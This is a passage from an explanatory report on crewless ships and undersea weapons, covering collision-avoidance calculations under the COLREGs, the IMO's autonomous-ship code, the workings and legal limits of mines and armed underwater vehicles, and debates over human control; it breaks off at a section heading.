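Suppose a crewless ship is steering north at 10 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, is steering west at 10 knots. The closest point of approach is the smallest distance the two will reach if both hold course and speed. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to the crewless ship and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time

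t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance is then d = |**r** + t**v**|.

With east written first and north second, **r** is (3, 4). The other ship's velocity is (−10, 0) and the crewless ship's is (0, 10), so **v** is (−10, −10). That gives t = 70/200 = 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. The other ship will then be half a nautical mile west and half a nautical mile north of the crewless ship, so d is about 0.7 nautical miles.

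The ships are crossing, rather than meeting head-on or overtaking, because their courses are 90 degrees apart. The other ship is 37 degrees to the right of the crewless ship's bow, so the crewless ship has to give way if there is a risk of collision.

The rules don't specify whether a closest approach of 0.7 miles counts as a risk. The bearing changes by only 3 degrees in the first six minutes, which is a warning sign. If the radar has the other ship's course wrong by 10 degrees, the true closest approach could also be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1 miles. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, so the ship should treat this as a risk and act.

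Turning 30 degrees to starboard raises the closest approach to almost 2 miles and takes the crewless ship well behind the other. If it waits 12 minutes before making the same turn, the closest approach is only 1.2 miles. Turning 20 degrees to port (left) would be dangerous because it would bring the ships within 0.2 miles of each other. Slowing to 5 knots without turning would also work, keeping the ships at least 2.2 miles apart.

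Human officers learn to produce the same figures. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system in which students pick out the dangerous ship and report the distance and time of closest approach, as an officer would to a captain who is not on the bridge. A crewless ship could send that report ashore in a very short message, but only while its link is working.

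### How software chooses a course

The software first detects other vessels by radar, by camera and through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position and speed. It combines repeated detections into a track for each vessel and calculates the closest approach. It then classifies the encounter, which requires numerical limits where the rules give none. For example, Rule 14 covers a ship "ahead or nearly ahead". *Staying on Spec* (2026), which presents a method for monitoring rule compliance in real time, defines this as within 10 degrees of the bow.

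Next, the software scores the possible courses. A simple scheme could add 100 points for each mile by which the closest approach falls short of 1.5 miles, and 100 for any turn to port. It could add 30 points for turning less than 30 degrees, because the other ship might not notice, and one point for each degree off course. The software would then choose the course with the lowest total.

| New course | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Points |
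| --- | --- | --- |
| 330 (30 degrees to port) | 0.6 | 220 |
| 000 (no change) | 0.7 | 109 |
| 010 | 1.1 | 76 |
| 020 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 030 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 060 | 3.1 | 60 |

The ship turns to 030. It then repeats the whole process, because the other ship may also turn.

Penalizing port turns instead of forbidding them is one way to build in Rule 2. If there were rocks to starboard, a ship forbidden to turn to port might have no acceptable course left, while one that scored its options could still choose the least bad. Designers have to choose the size of the penalty in advance, as with the weights in the rock example.

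The oldest of several kinds of method uses if-then rules. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a version based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no. This version turns distance, speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", which a supervisor can easily check.

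The velocity obstacle method rules out every combination of course and speed that leads to a collision and picks from the rest. In the example, a course of 344 at 10 knots would hit the other ship after 25 minutes, so the method would rule out that course and a band of courses on either side. Model predictive control simulates many manoeuvres over the next few minutes, carries out the first step of the best one, and starts again. This makes it easy to include other hazards, such as shallow water. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) covers both collisions and groundings, since a ship that turns away from traffic may run aground.

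Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error in simulation. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, traces this work from programs trained only to avoid collisions to ones also rewarded for following the rules. A program can fail in situations that were rare in its training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) addresses this by searching for encounters in which the program breaks a formal version of the rules. That version defines "early" action by the give-way vessel as manoeuvring within a set time and removing the risk within twice that time. The study concentrates on cases where the autonomous ship has to give way, so it provides little evidence about the harder judgement of when a stand-on ship should stop waiting for the other ship to act.

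### Trials and counts

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports the best recent test on water. Two quarter-scale boats met in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters, with no collisions and no rule violations. Each boat replanned ten times a second and predicted what the other would do. In one crossing, the stand-on boat had not yet started moving, so the give-way boat planned to go straight ahead. Two seconds later the stand-on boat had picked up speed, and the give-way boat turned to starboard and passed behind it.

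Twenty successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. A team would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its software fails less than once in a thousand. Both boats also ran the same planner, which made each much easier for the other to predict than a fishing boat with a tired skipper would be.

In the work covered here, language models have been tried only in simulation. In one *Navigation-GPT* (2025) test, the model met another ship head-on. Both should have turned, but the other ship held its course. The model turned to starboard, and the two passed only 0.16 nautical miles (300 metres) apart. That is acceptable in an emergency, but most officers would want far more room in open water. In a second head-on encounter, the model recognised the situation after 99 seconds and finished its manoeuvre at 460 seconds.

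Simulation is more useful when researchers use it to look for failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests a collision-avoidance system without examining its internal workings. It sends several simulated ships toward the system's vessel and varies their routes to find any that cause a collision. This is a better test than a list of textbook encounters because the tester does not have to guess the system's weak point in advance. Each collision found this way still needs review, since it may have been unavoidable for any software.

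### Where the rules give less help

The system in that stress test deals with threats one at a time in order of priority, which the paper identifies as a potential weakness. The rules encourage this approach because they define crossing, head-on and overtaking for two vessels. Suppose a fishing boat has its nets out one mile from the crewless ship, on a bearing of 030. Software that considered only the westbound ship would choose course 030 and head for the nets, arriving in six minutes. Software that scored both vessels together could slow the crewless ship to 5 knots and hold its course, keeping it 2.2 miles from the westbound ship and half a mile from the fishing boat.

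The crewless ship might not know the fishing boat was there. According to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, transponders are mandatory for ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size. Most small fishing boats therefore don't have to carry one. Rule 6 states that radar may miss small vessels too. A ship travelling at 10 knots has 12 minutes to avoid a stationary boat it detects at 2 miles, but three minutes if it detects the boat at half a mile.

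A camera also has to recognise what a boat is doing, because a powered vessel must keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, whichever side it is on. This applies only if the fishing gear restricts the boat's ability to manoeuvre, so nets and trawls count but trolling lines do not.

The rules on overtaking, head-on meetings and crossings apply only to vessels "in sight of one another", meaning that one can observe the other visually. When fog prevents this, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither vessel has the right to stand on (keep its course and speed). A ship that classified encounters from radar alone could hold its course when the rules required it to avoid a close approach, so its software has to track whether each vessel is in sight.

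Other ships also break the rules. The 2025 review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations were the largest contributing factor. Suppose the crewless ship is now the westbound one, and the northbound ship, which should give way, wanders 16 degrees to port onto a collision course. Software can predict the collision as easily as any other closest approach, but it has to decide when to stop waiting for the other ship to give way. Turning north after 12 minutes would keep the ships at least 2.6 miles apart. Turning after 22 minutes would bring them to within 0.6 miles of each other, and a real ship also needs time to turn. Acting too early is also risky, because the other ship may be about to make the correct turn. Whenever the crewless ship acts, it should turn to starboard, because under Rule 17 it should not turn to port for a vessel on its port side.

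"Good seamanship" is the hardest term to program. Expressions such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, and the right distance depends on the place. Passing a mile away is close in mid-ocean but impossible in a harbour entrance. Designers can choose different thresholds for different waters and test them against the decisions of experienced officers, but after an accident a court may still decide that a careful sailor would have done something else.

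### Surfacing beneath traffic

An underwater vehicle coming up to check in cannot see the surface until it gets there. If it rises from a depth of 50 metres at half a metre a second, the climb takes 100 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots covers about 770 metres. The biggest ships reach some 20 metres below the surface, so one could strike the vehicle well before its antenna is clear of the water.

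A sensible plan is to stop below the deepest keels, listen in every direction, and rise only if nothing seems to be approaching. Rule 7's bearing test also works with sound, so a ship that gets louder on a steady bearing is probably coming straight at the vehicle. But a ship is often quietest from directly ahead, because its hull blocks some of the propeller noise. A sailing boat or a drifting fishing boat may make almost no noise.

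Staying at the surface is also risky. Suppose the vehicle surfaces in a shipping lane five nautical miles wide, used by one 50-metre-wide ship every ten minutes. If it stays there for 15 minutes, unseen and unable to move, its chance of being in a ship's path is about 0.8 per cent. Over ten such check-ins, the chance rises to about 8 per cent, so it is worth travelling a few miles to check in outside the lane.

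The rules apply to vessels "upon the high seas", which on an ordinary reading doesn't include a submerged vehicle. Once at the surface, it may count as a powered vessel with the usual duties. Its operator could argue that it is "restricted in her ability to maneuver", a status that can cover surveying and underwater operations, but only if the nature of the work limits its movement. Surfacing to make a call is unlikely to qualify. American submarines may show a flashing amber beacon to identify themselves, and an uncrewed vehicle could also carry a light, but a vehicle meant to stay hidden will not use one. It should dive if a ship approaches, on the assumption that nobody can see it.

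### Lookouts and vessels

Whether a crewless ship can obey Rule 5 is disputed. On the strict reading, "sight and hearing" means human senses, and radar and cameras are the "other available means" that add to them. A ship with no human lookout would therefore break the rule as soon as it left port. On the broader reading, cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing if they do the job well enough. The rule's stated purpose, "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision", supports the broader reading but also sets a higher standard, because the system must work out what a light means, which is harder than detecting it.

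The broader reading is most convincing when a person ashore watches the cameras over a working link, and weaker when the software operates alone. A court might accept good detection records as proof of a proper lookout, or it might hold that an appraisal needs a person. The text of the rule does not settle this.

A separate argument is over which uncrewed craft count as vessels. Rule 3 defines "vessel" to include "every description of water craft" that is "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The definition doesn't mention a crew, so an ocean-going ship like Sea Hunter fits easily. The case is less clear for a small survey vehicle that carries little except its own instruments. Carrying them could count as transportation, or the vehicle could be considered equipment, like a drifting buoy.

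If an uncrewed craft is not a vessel, it has no right to stand on under the collision rules, and other ships have no duty under them to give way to it. Its owner would still face ordinary claims for damage. Treating any self-propelled craft at the surface as a vessel seems safer, since a sailor who sees one coming can't be expected to know what it is carrying.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

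In May 2026 the IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the IMO has invited governments to apply it as far as practicable to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Their navigation systems should comply with the COLREGs, act in good time, and avoid creating a new danger while escaping another. Each ship needs a defined operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which it can work safely, including traffic, weather and communications. If it leaves that envelope, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have chosen and tested in advance. The fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment.

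The code requires every ship to have exactly one human master at a time, who can be ashore. It also expects operators to be able to take over from the software at any time, so it doesn't provide for cargo ships that routinely spend days out of contact. When the link fails, the ship should take the necessary action, which may include entering a fallback state, while its software continues to avoid traffic.

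The code favours the broader reading of Rule 5, the lookout rule. Remote operators may keep watch from a control centre, which a government may treat as directly associated with the ship's bridge. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to decide the point, according to the main text of the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The code supplements the collision rules without amending them, so a court could still read Rule 5 strictly.

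A mandatory code is not due to come into force until January 2032, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The committee is due to start designing an "experience-building phase" in December 2026 and adopt the code by July 2030. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. Evidence from real voyages is still limited, though Japan told the committee about trials with four ships and two control centres.

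The code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. Uncrewed naval vessels are therefore excluded whether or not they count as warships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline, but even if Seahawk does not meet that definition, it is excluded as a government ship.

The COLREGs have no such exclusion. They let governments vary the lights, shapes and sound signals of warships and vessels of unusual design, but they don't similarly exempt these vessels from keeping a lookout or giving way. The US Navy can therefore put a non-standard light on a crewless ship, but the ship must still keep a lookout under Rule 5 and turn to starboard for a merchant ship it meets head-on.

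## Undersea weapons that wait and engage without communication

Navies have used naval mines, which attack without contact with anyone, for more than 150 years. After a crew lays a mine and leaves, nobody confirms its targets and usually nobody can stop it. The mine is the oldest long-dwell weapon, one that stays in place for days to years and can attack without a new order. Later designs launch a torpedo instead of exploding on the spot. Ukraine, Britain and the United States have also tried out armed vehicles that travel to their positions by themselves.

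### How a mine selects a ship

The first mines exploded on contact with any vessel's hull. They sank three battleships in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Mines that had broken loose went on sinking coastal boats for years afterwards, and a Chinese delegate told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that they had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

An influence mine doesn't need to touch the ship. Britain laid the first ones in 1918, and Germany, Britain and the United States used them heavily in the Second World War. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving ship lowers the water pressure beneath it. The mine's sensors measure one or more of these effects, and what follows is a short sequence of checks:

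1. The mine stays in a low-power state until a sensor reading rises above the normal background.
2. It compares the strength, length and pattern of the reading with stored values for the kind of ship its planners want to hit. This pattern is the ship's signature.
3. If the reading matches, it applies the conditions that people set before laying.
4. It fires if every condition is met, and otherwise goes back to waiting.

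The usual conditions are an arming delay, a ship count and an active period.

| Condition | Effect | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arming delay | The mine can't fire for a set time after laying | The minelayer can get away, and governments can warn shipping |
| Ship count | The mine lets a set number of matching ships pass before it fires | Sweepers may wrongly conclude that a channel is clear |
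| Active period | The mine can't fire after a set date | The navy that laid it can use the water later |

Suppose a mine has an arming delay of three days, a ship count set to fire on the fourth match, and an active period of 60 days. A warship passes safely on day 2, before the mine arms. The mine then counts three matching ships, on days 5, 9 and 12. On day 14 a large ferry with a signature close to a warship's passes, and the mine explodes under it. The mine does not check a ship's flag or cargo, or whether the war is still going on.

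The other side can also change its ships' signatures. In November 1939 the British found a German magnetic mine intact on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary, and worked out what triggered it. They then fitted ships with electric cables that cancelled much of the hull's magnetic field. Mine designers responded by combining sensors, so that ships had to hide several effects at once and sweepers had to imitate them. A ship's pressure effect is the hardest to imitate, because doing so takes something about as big as a ship.

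Magnetic mines can detonate when no ship is present. On 4 August 1972, a solar storm disturbed the Earth's magnetic field strongly enough to set off dozens of American magnetic mines off North Vietnam almost at once. The mines worked as designed, since the magnetic field around them really had changed.

### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

An ordinary mine has to be close to its target, so closing a wide passage takes many mines. If each covers 50 metres on either side, a line across a 100 km strait needs 1,000. Mines that could attack targets up to 1 km away would cut that to 50.

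CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", entered US Navy service in 1979. Ships, submarines or aircraft laid it in deep water, where it stayed moored with a lightweight Mk 46 torpedo inside a capsule. Its acoustic sensors picked up passing vessels, and its processor was meant to ignore surface ships. When the processor classified a sound as a submarine within range, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and homed in. The Navy intended CAPTOR for places such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the Atlantic.

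CAPTOR's attack involved two separate machine classifications. The capsule classified a sound, and about a minute later the torpedo locked on to whatever its sonar found, which could be a different vessel. Telling a submarine from a freighter is much easier than telling a Soviet submarine from an American one. The normal safeguard in any minefield is to keep friendly vessels out, which requires their captains to have an accurate chart of it.

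The US Navy withdrew CAPTOR after the Cold War. Around 2020 it disclosed a successor, Hammerhead, a moored capsule holding the newer Mk 54 lightweight torpedo. Orca, the Navy's extra-large vehicle, was to carry Hammerhead, which would let the Navy lay a minefield in waters where a ship or aircraft would be noticed. The Navy does not appear to have announced that Hammerhead is in service, and Orca's future is in doubt.

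If Hammerhead goes ahead in this form, a vehicle out of contact will lay weapons that are also out of contact. Australia has shown sea mines among the payloads for Ghost Shark, so the US Navy is not alone in considering this. The recorded position of each mine would be only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of its own position. If that estimate drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, then after the 444 km outward leg of the ten-day example the vehicle would lay its mines up to about 2.2 km from their recorded positions. Anyone who later had to warn ships about the minefield, or clear it, would be working from those records. A satellite fix just before laying would solve most of this problem, but the vehicle would have to expose an antenna.

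### Excalibur fires a torpedo

On 13 September 2026 the uncrewed British submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range on the west coast of Scotland. According to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before. (AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.) The US Navy's office for rapid purchases had approved the project only in February, according to Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026).

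Excalibur is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. The Mk 48, the standard American submarine torpedo, is designed to sink large ships and deep-diving submarines. It is nearly 6 metres long and weighs about 1.7 tonnes, so it is too big and heavy for small uncrewed vehicles to carry.

The trial was modest. Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, explains that it used an exercise torpedo to prove the mechanical, electrical and software interfaces between the weapon and the vehicle. Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, calls it "still just a proof of concept". None of these accounts mentions Excalibur having to find its own target.

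They also do not identify who gave the order to fire or how it reached the vehicle. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* gives the most specific detail, reporting that engineers fitted Excalibur with a "specialist management system to fire and control" the torpedo. That describes equipment on the vehicle but does not establish whether a person triggered the launch over a link or loaded it into the mission plan beforehand.

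A person very probably gave the order to fire, if only because range staff don't normally let software decide the moment of a first launch. Janes reports that during an exercise in August 2025, Royal Navy operators in Australia controlled Excalibur in British waters, more than 16,000 km away. Control at that distance requires some kind of link above the water, which could also carry an order to fire. But it is still an inference that a person gave the order, and the trial is weak evidence for or against autonomous attack.

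Having to surface for permission to fire would be awkward in war. Suppose an armed vehicle at a depth of 100 metres detects a ship moving at 10 knots. Rising at half a metre a second, the vehicle needs over three minutes to reach the surface. If the call and the answer take another five minutes, the ship will have moved 2.6 km. The vehicle will also have lost track of the ship for part of that time and raised an antenna above the water near an enemy. A navy could accept this delay and risk when the target is a slow merchant ship, but would be unlikely to when it is a destroyer.

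A submarine's crew can normally steer a Mk 48 torpedo or correct its target after launch through a thin wire. If a crewless vehicle fired the torpedo without a communication link of its own, the wire would connect only to the vehicle's software, and the torpedo would have to complete the attack using its own sonar. The US Navy gives the torpedo's speed as more than 28 knots and its range as more than 8 km. At 28 knots, an 8 km run takes a little over nine minutes, during which a merchant ship at 15 knots could travel 4.3 km and enter the area the torpedo is searching.

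Naval Today reports that the next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use Anduril's Dive-XL and is meant to cover "command and control architectures" and tactical scenarios. The two navies have shown that a crewless vehicle can launch the weapon, but have left how people will command it to a later trial.

### Marichka and Sub Sea Baby

Ukraine has gone further in wartime, with vehicles that are themselves weapons. Furgolle points out that a guided torpedo fits the usual definition of a drone, and that the main difference is whether anyone expects it back. One-way underwater drones make that distinction less clear because they are not expected back either.

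Ukraine announced the first successful test of its underwater drone Marichka in August 2023. The drone is 6 metres long and 1 metre wide, and cost 16 million hryvnias, then about $430,000. Its developers say it has a range of up to 1,000 km. It is meant to hit ships below the waterline or bridge supports, but can also carry cargo or scout. It can lie dormant until a timer or a signal wakes it.

If the vehicle wakes on a timer, people make their last decision before launch. If Marichka leaves on Monday with orders to attack a pier at dawn on Friday, it will attack even if a ceasefire starts on Wednesday or a hospital ship has taken the berth. If it wakes on a signal, someone can wait until Friday to decide whether to send it. But neither sound nor radio easily reaches a vehicle on the seabed, so a timer is much easier to arrange for one hidden on the bottom of a hostile harbour, although it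 gives people less control.

Here too, silence can mean either that no signal was sent or that one was sent and lost. If a vehicle is set to wake on a signal and the signal fails, it does nothing, which is safe but means the commander's order is not carried out. If it is set to attack unless it receives a cancellation, jamming the cancellation would cause the attack.

Navigation limits what Marichka can hit. A drift of 0.5 per cent produces a position error of 5 km after 1,000 km, and a bridge support is only a few metres wide. To hit one, the vehicle would need a satellite fix near the end of its journey, a person steering it, or a sensor that recognises the target. Ukraine does not appear to have confirmed any combat use of Marichka.

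Ukraine has confirmed using a different vehicle, Sub Sea Baby. In December 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine announced that one had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in port at Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. Rafidiarimanda cites the strike as a reason not to treat Excalibur as a world first, because Ukraine had already used armed uncrewed vehicles in war. How the vehicle navigated to the submarine is not public. The target was moored, as at Benghazi, and moored targets are the easiest to hit without a communication link.

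### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy coast. President Putin presented it in 2018, and in October 2025 he announced a test in which it left its carrier submarine and ran on its own reactor. Many published figures for it are Russian claims or outside estimates.

Poseidon travels to its target, unlike weapons that wait for one to pass. If the target is a city or a naval base, whose position is fixed, Poseidon has no need to classify passing ships. At 56 knots, one of the lower estimates of its speed, it would take four days to travel 10,000 km, a distance a ballistic missile covers in about half an hour. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, but a war could end, or turn out to have begun by mistake, while a Poseidon was still in mid-ocean. Russia does not appear to have explained whether anyone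 could stop a Poseidon after launch.

The weapon would also have to navigate. Over 10,000 km, a drift of 0.02 per cent, the best that a manufacturer has published for a long voyage, would put it 2 km off, and a drift of 0.5 per cent would put it 50 km off. The lower drift would be hard to achieve in the deep ocean, where a Doppler log can't detect the seabed. A very large warhead makes up for an error of 2 km, but not for one of 50 km that leaves the weapon aground on the wrong stretch of coast.

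### Why most alarms can be wrong

Any weapon that attacks passing ships has to classify them, and a classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose the sensor and its software are right 95 per cent of the time. They recognise 95 of every 100 targets, and they correctly pass over 95 of every 100 other vessels. Suppose also that 2 of every 100 vessels going by are targets. For 10,000 vessels the results are:

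| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 targets | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 other vessels | 490 | 9,310 |

Of the 680 alarms, 490 (72 per cent) are for the wrong vessel. The software rarely mistakes another vessel for the target, but there are so many other vessels that the false alarms outnumber the correct ones.

False alarms are a nuisance for a surveillance sensor, because a person can check each one, but a mine can fire only once and has no one to check its target. It raises an alarm for about one vessel in 15, so in a channel with 20 ships a day it would probably fire within a day or two, with a 72 per cent chance of hitting an unintended target. A ship count, which delays the explosion until, say, the fifth alarm, doesn't help because the fifth alarm is as likely to be wrong as the first.

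The result depends on the accuracy and on the share of targets in the traffic.

| Accuracy | Targets among passing vessels | Alarms that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2% | 72% |
| 99% | 2% | 33% |
| 95%, two independent sensors that must agree | 2% | 12% |
| 95% | 20% | 17% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |

Designers combine sensors partly because requiring two to agree seems a simple fix, but it also raises the share of targets missed from 5 to about 10 per cent. The 12 per cent figure assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. A big ferry may well fool both, because it is as loud and as magnetic as a landing ship.

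The 95 per cent accuracy figure is doubtful. A navy can record thousands of merchant ships in peacetime, but it has far fewer recordings of an enemy's newest submarine, and perhaps none of that submarine when it is damaged, overloaded or running on one engine. The weapon is therefore likely to be less accurate in war than on the engineers' own recordings.

Planners can reach the better results in the lower rows of the table without improving the sensor, by raising the share of detected vessels that are targets. CAPTOR did this by being laid in deep water and ignoring surface ships. Hardly any civilian vessels travel submerged, so if friendly submarines stayed away, most of the remaining contacts would be hostile. The same weapon set to attack surface ships in a busy strait would face the low share of targets shown in the table's first row.

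The share of passing ships that are targets can also fall after the weapon is in place. When a war ends, warships go home and merchant traffic picks up. If no targets pass, every alarm is false, however good the sensor is.

### Limits that planners can set

People can restrict a long-dwell weapon in advance by area, target type and time, and they can make it neutralise itself. Each of these limits reduces the harm that a wrong classification can do, whether or not they amount to human control.

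A seabed mine stays in place, so the area it endangers is simple to define. A weapon that launches a torpedo endangers a much larger area. If the torpedo can run 8 km, the danger zone is a circle of about 200 square kilometres, compared with less than 0.01 square kilometres for a mine that is dangerous out to 50 metres.

A rule such as "never fire outside the square" is not enough for a vehicle, because the torpedo can leave the square after launch. The survey square in the ten-day example is a little over 13 km on a side, so even its centre is less than 8 km from the edge. The torpedo needs its own limit, such as shutting down after 4 km. With that limit, the vehicle could safely fire only from the middle of the square, about 16 per cent of the area, and less once planners subtract a margin for position error.

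**Target type.** Planners can set the software to attack only vessels that match a list of enemy signatures, or to attack anything that does not match a list of friendly and civilian ones. The first setting is far safer for civilians, because the second would allow an attack on a fishing boat whose signature nobody had recorded. However, the first setting lets new or altered warships through, and an enemy who knows that navies prefer it has a reason to make warships sound like freighters.

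**Active time.** Delaying when mines become active gives ships time to leave. In May 1972 the United States laid mines in the approaches to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, and set them to become active about three days later. President Nixon announced this on television. Some foreign ships left in time, but most stayed, and the mines trapped them in the harbour for months.

An end date matters even more because a ceasefire reduces the share of passing vessels that are legitimate targets. But the shorter the active period, the more often a navy must return to lay new mines, which is dangerous in hostile water, so commanders always have a reason to choose a long one.

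When its operating period ends, a weapon can neutralise itself by exploding, flooding, or permanently disconnecting whatever would fire it. Exploding endangers anyone nearby, while the other two methods leave a charge on the seabed, the same trade-off as in scuttling an attack boat. The battery running down sets a crude second limit, but nobody can predict the date exactly.

The Haiphong mines had self-neutralisation timers. When American crews went to sweep the area in 1973, they set off only one mine, because nearly all the others had already destroyed or disabled themselves. The timers worked well, but sweeping was still necessary. If self-neutralisation works 99 per cent of the time, a field of 1,000 mines has about ten live ones left, and even a field of 100 has only a 37 per cent chance of having none. A captain can't tell a dead mine from a live one, so the water stays closed until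 someone has checked it.

A navy could also switch a weapon off by sound, through a seabed network or a modem lowered from a ship. This would restore some control wherever the signal reaches, as long as the command carries an authentication code. Harbour defenders long ago had similar control over mines that they fired through a cable from shore.

### The Hague Convention of 1907

The one treaty written specifically about naval mines is Hague Convention VIII, which was a direct response to the drifting mines of the Russo-Japanese War. Its best-known rule bars states from laying an unanchored contact mine unless it becomes harmless within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts less than 2 km in that hour, while one that stayed armed for a month could drift more than 1,300 km.

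The same article also requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. The torpedo rule gets less attention, but as written it applies to a torpedo launched from a capsule or a crewless vehicle. Under it, a Mk 48 that loses its target and settles on the seabed must not stay dangerous.

The convention is much weaker on anchored mines. States at war promise to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, but the convention doesn't specify how long. Once they stop watching over a minefield, they must tell shipowners where the danger zones are, but only as soon as military needs allow. After the war, each side must remove its own mines. The convention also forbids laying contact mines off enemy ports if the sole purpose is to intercept commercial shipping, but a government can nearly always claim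 another purpose.

The delegates wrote these rules for the technology of 1907. The term "automatic contact mines" does not cover influence mines, which came a decade later, or CAPTOR and armed vehicles. Marichka is not a contact mine, and it is not much like a torpedo while it lies dormant on the seabed. The text does not require a weapon to distinguish a warship from a ferry. The treaty also applies only when every country in the war has joined it, and Russia never did.

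Mines are supposed to become harmless when they break loose from their moorings, whoever laid them, but events in the Black Sea show that this cannot be relied on. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, old contact mines began drifting towards Turkey and Romania, and navy divers had to destroy them near the Bosphorus and off the Romanian coast. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. In 2024, Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria agreed to clear the remaining mines together.

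Courts and lawyers have filled some of the gaps. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. It based this on "elementary considerations of humanity" rather than the 1907 convention, which applies in wartime. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, extends the one-hour limit to all free-floating mines. It also calls for states to announce armed mines unless the mines can detonate only against military targets. A mine whose alarms are wrong 72 per cent of the time would not qualify for that exemption. The manual is not binding, and neither it nor the convention defines what it means to lose control of a mine, which is when the hour begins.

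## Human control over a vessel that cannot be recalled

Planners can limit where a mine or armed vehicle attacks, what it attacks and for how long, but people disagree about whether this counts as control. Some argue that a commander who sets the limits has already decided to attack, and the weapon carries out that decision later. Others argue that control requires being able to intervene during the attack, which is impossible with a submerged vehicle that will not check in for another day.

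### Deciding in advance

The argument for control in advance starts with cases that hardly anyone objects to on grounds of human control. An artillery shell cannot be recalled, a torpedo without a guidance wire may run for nine minutes on its own sonar, and a submarine captain can carry out written orders at sea without asking anyone. In each case a person chose the target, or the kind of target, and accepted the consequences. On this view, a mine with an expiry date differs only in the longer gap between the decision and the explosion.

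In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Mines, including CAPTOR, meet this definition, but a weapon that only steers itself to a target a person has chosen does not. Marichka, sent on a timer to attack a particular pier, would presumably fall outside the definition, even though nobody could recall it.

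In a newer edition of the paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and they have no part in it after activation. So the commander has to be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

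A commander who lays a mine for 60 days in a channel used by 20 ships a day must take responsibility for 1,200 passages before the first one happens. The ICRC thinks a commander can do this only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

### Whether the target stays a target

Opponents of control in advance point out that circumstances change after launch. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is doing so, and a weapon launched in the morning would have no information that the bus had returned to its normal route at noon.

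When a vessel cannot be recalled, the usual approach is to limit it to targets whose status hardly changes. Under the law of armed conflict, a warship or a military radar is a military objective "by nature" because its function makes it one wherever it is. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that is triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine and that a merchant ship is unlikely to set off.

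That answers much of the objection for submarines in deep water. It works less well for surface ships, because a ferry can resemble a landing ship to a magnetic sensor. Even a correctly identified warship may have surrendered or have a rescue boat alongside. The law also requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, which changes over time. Sinking a frigate may matter a great deal in the week of an invasion and very little a month later.

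A ceasefire removes the reason to attack any target. Limiting a vessel to certain types of target protects civilians well, but it does not stop the vessel from breaking a ceasefire, because an enemy frigate is still a permitted type of target after the ceasefire begins.

### Whether a captain would do better

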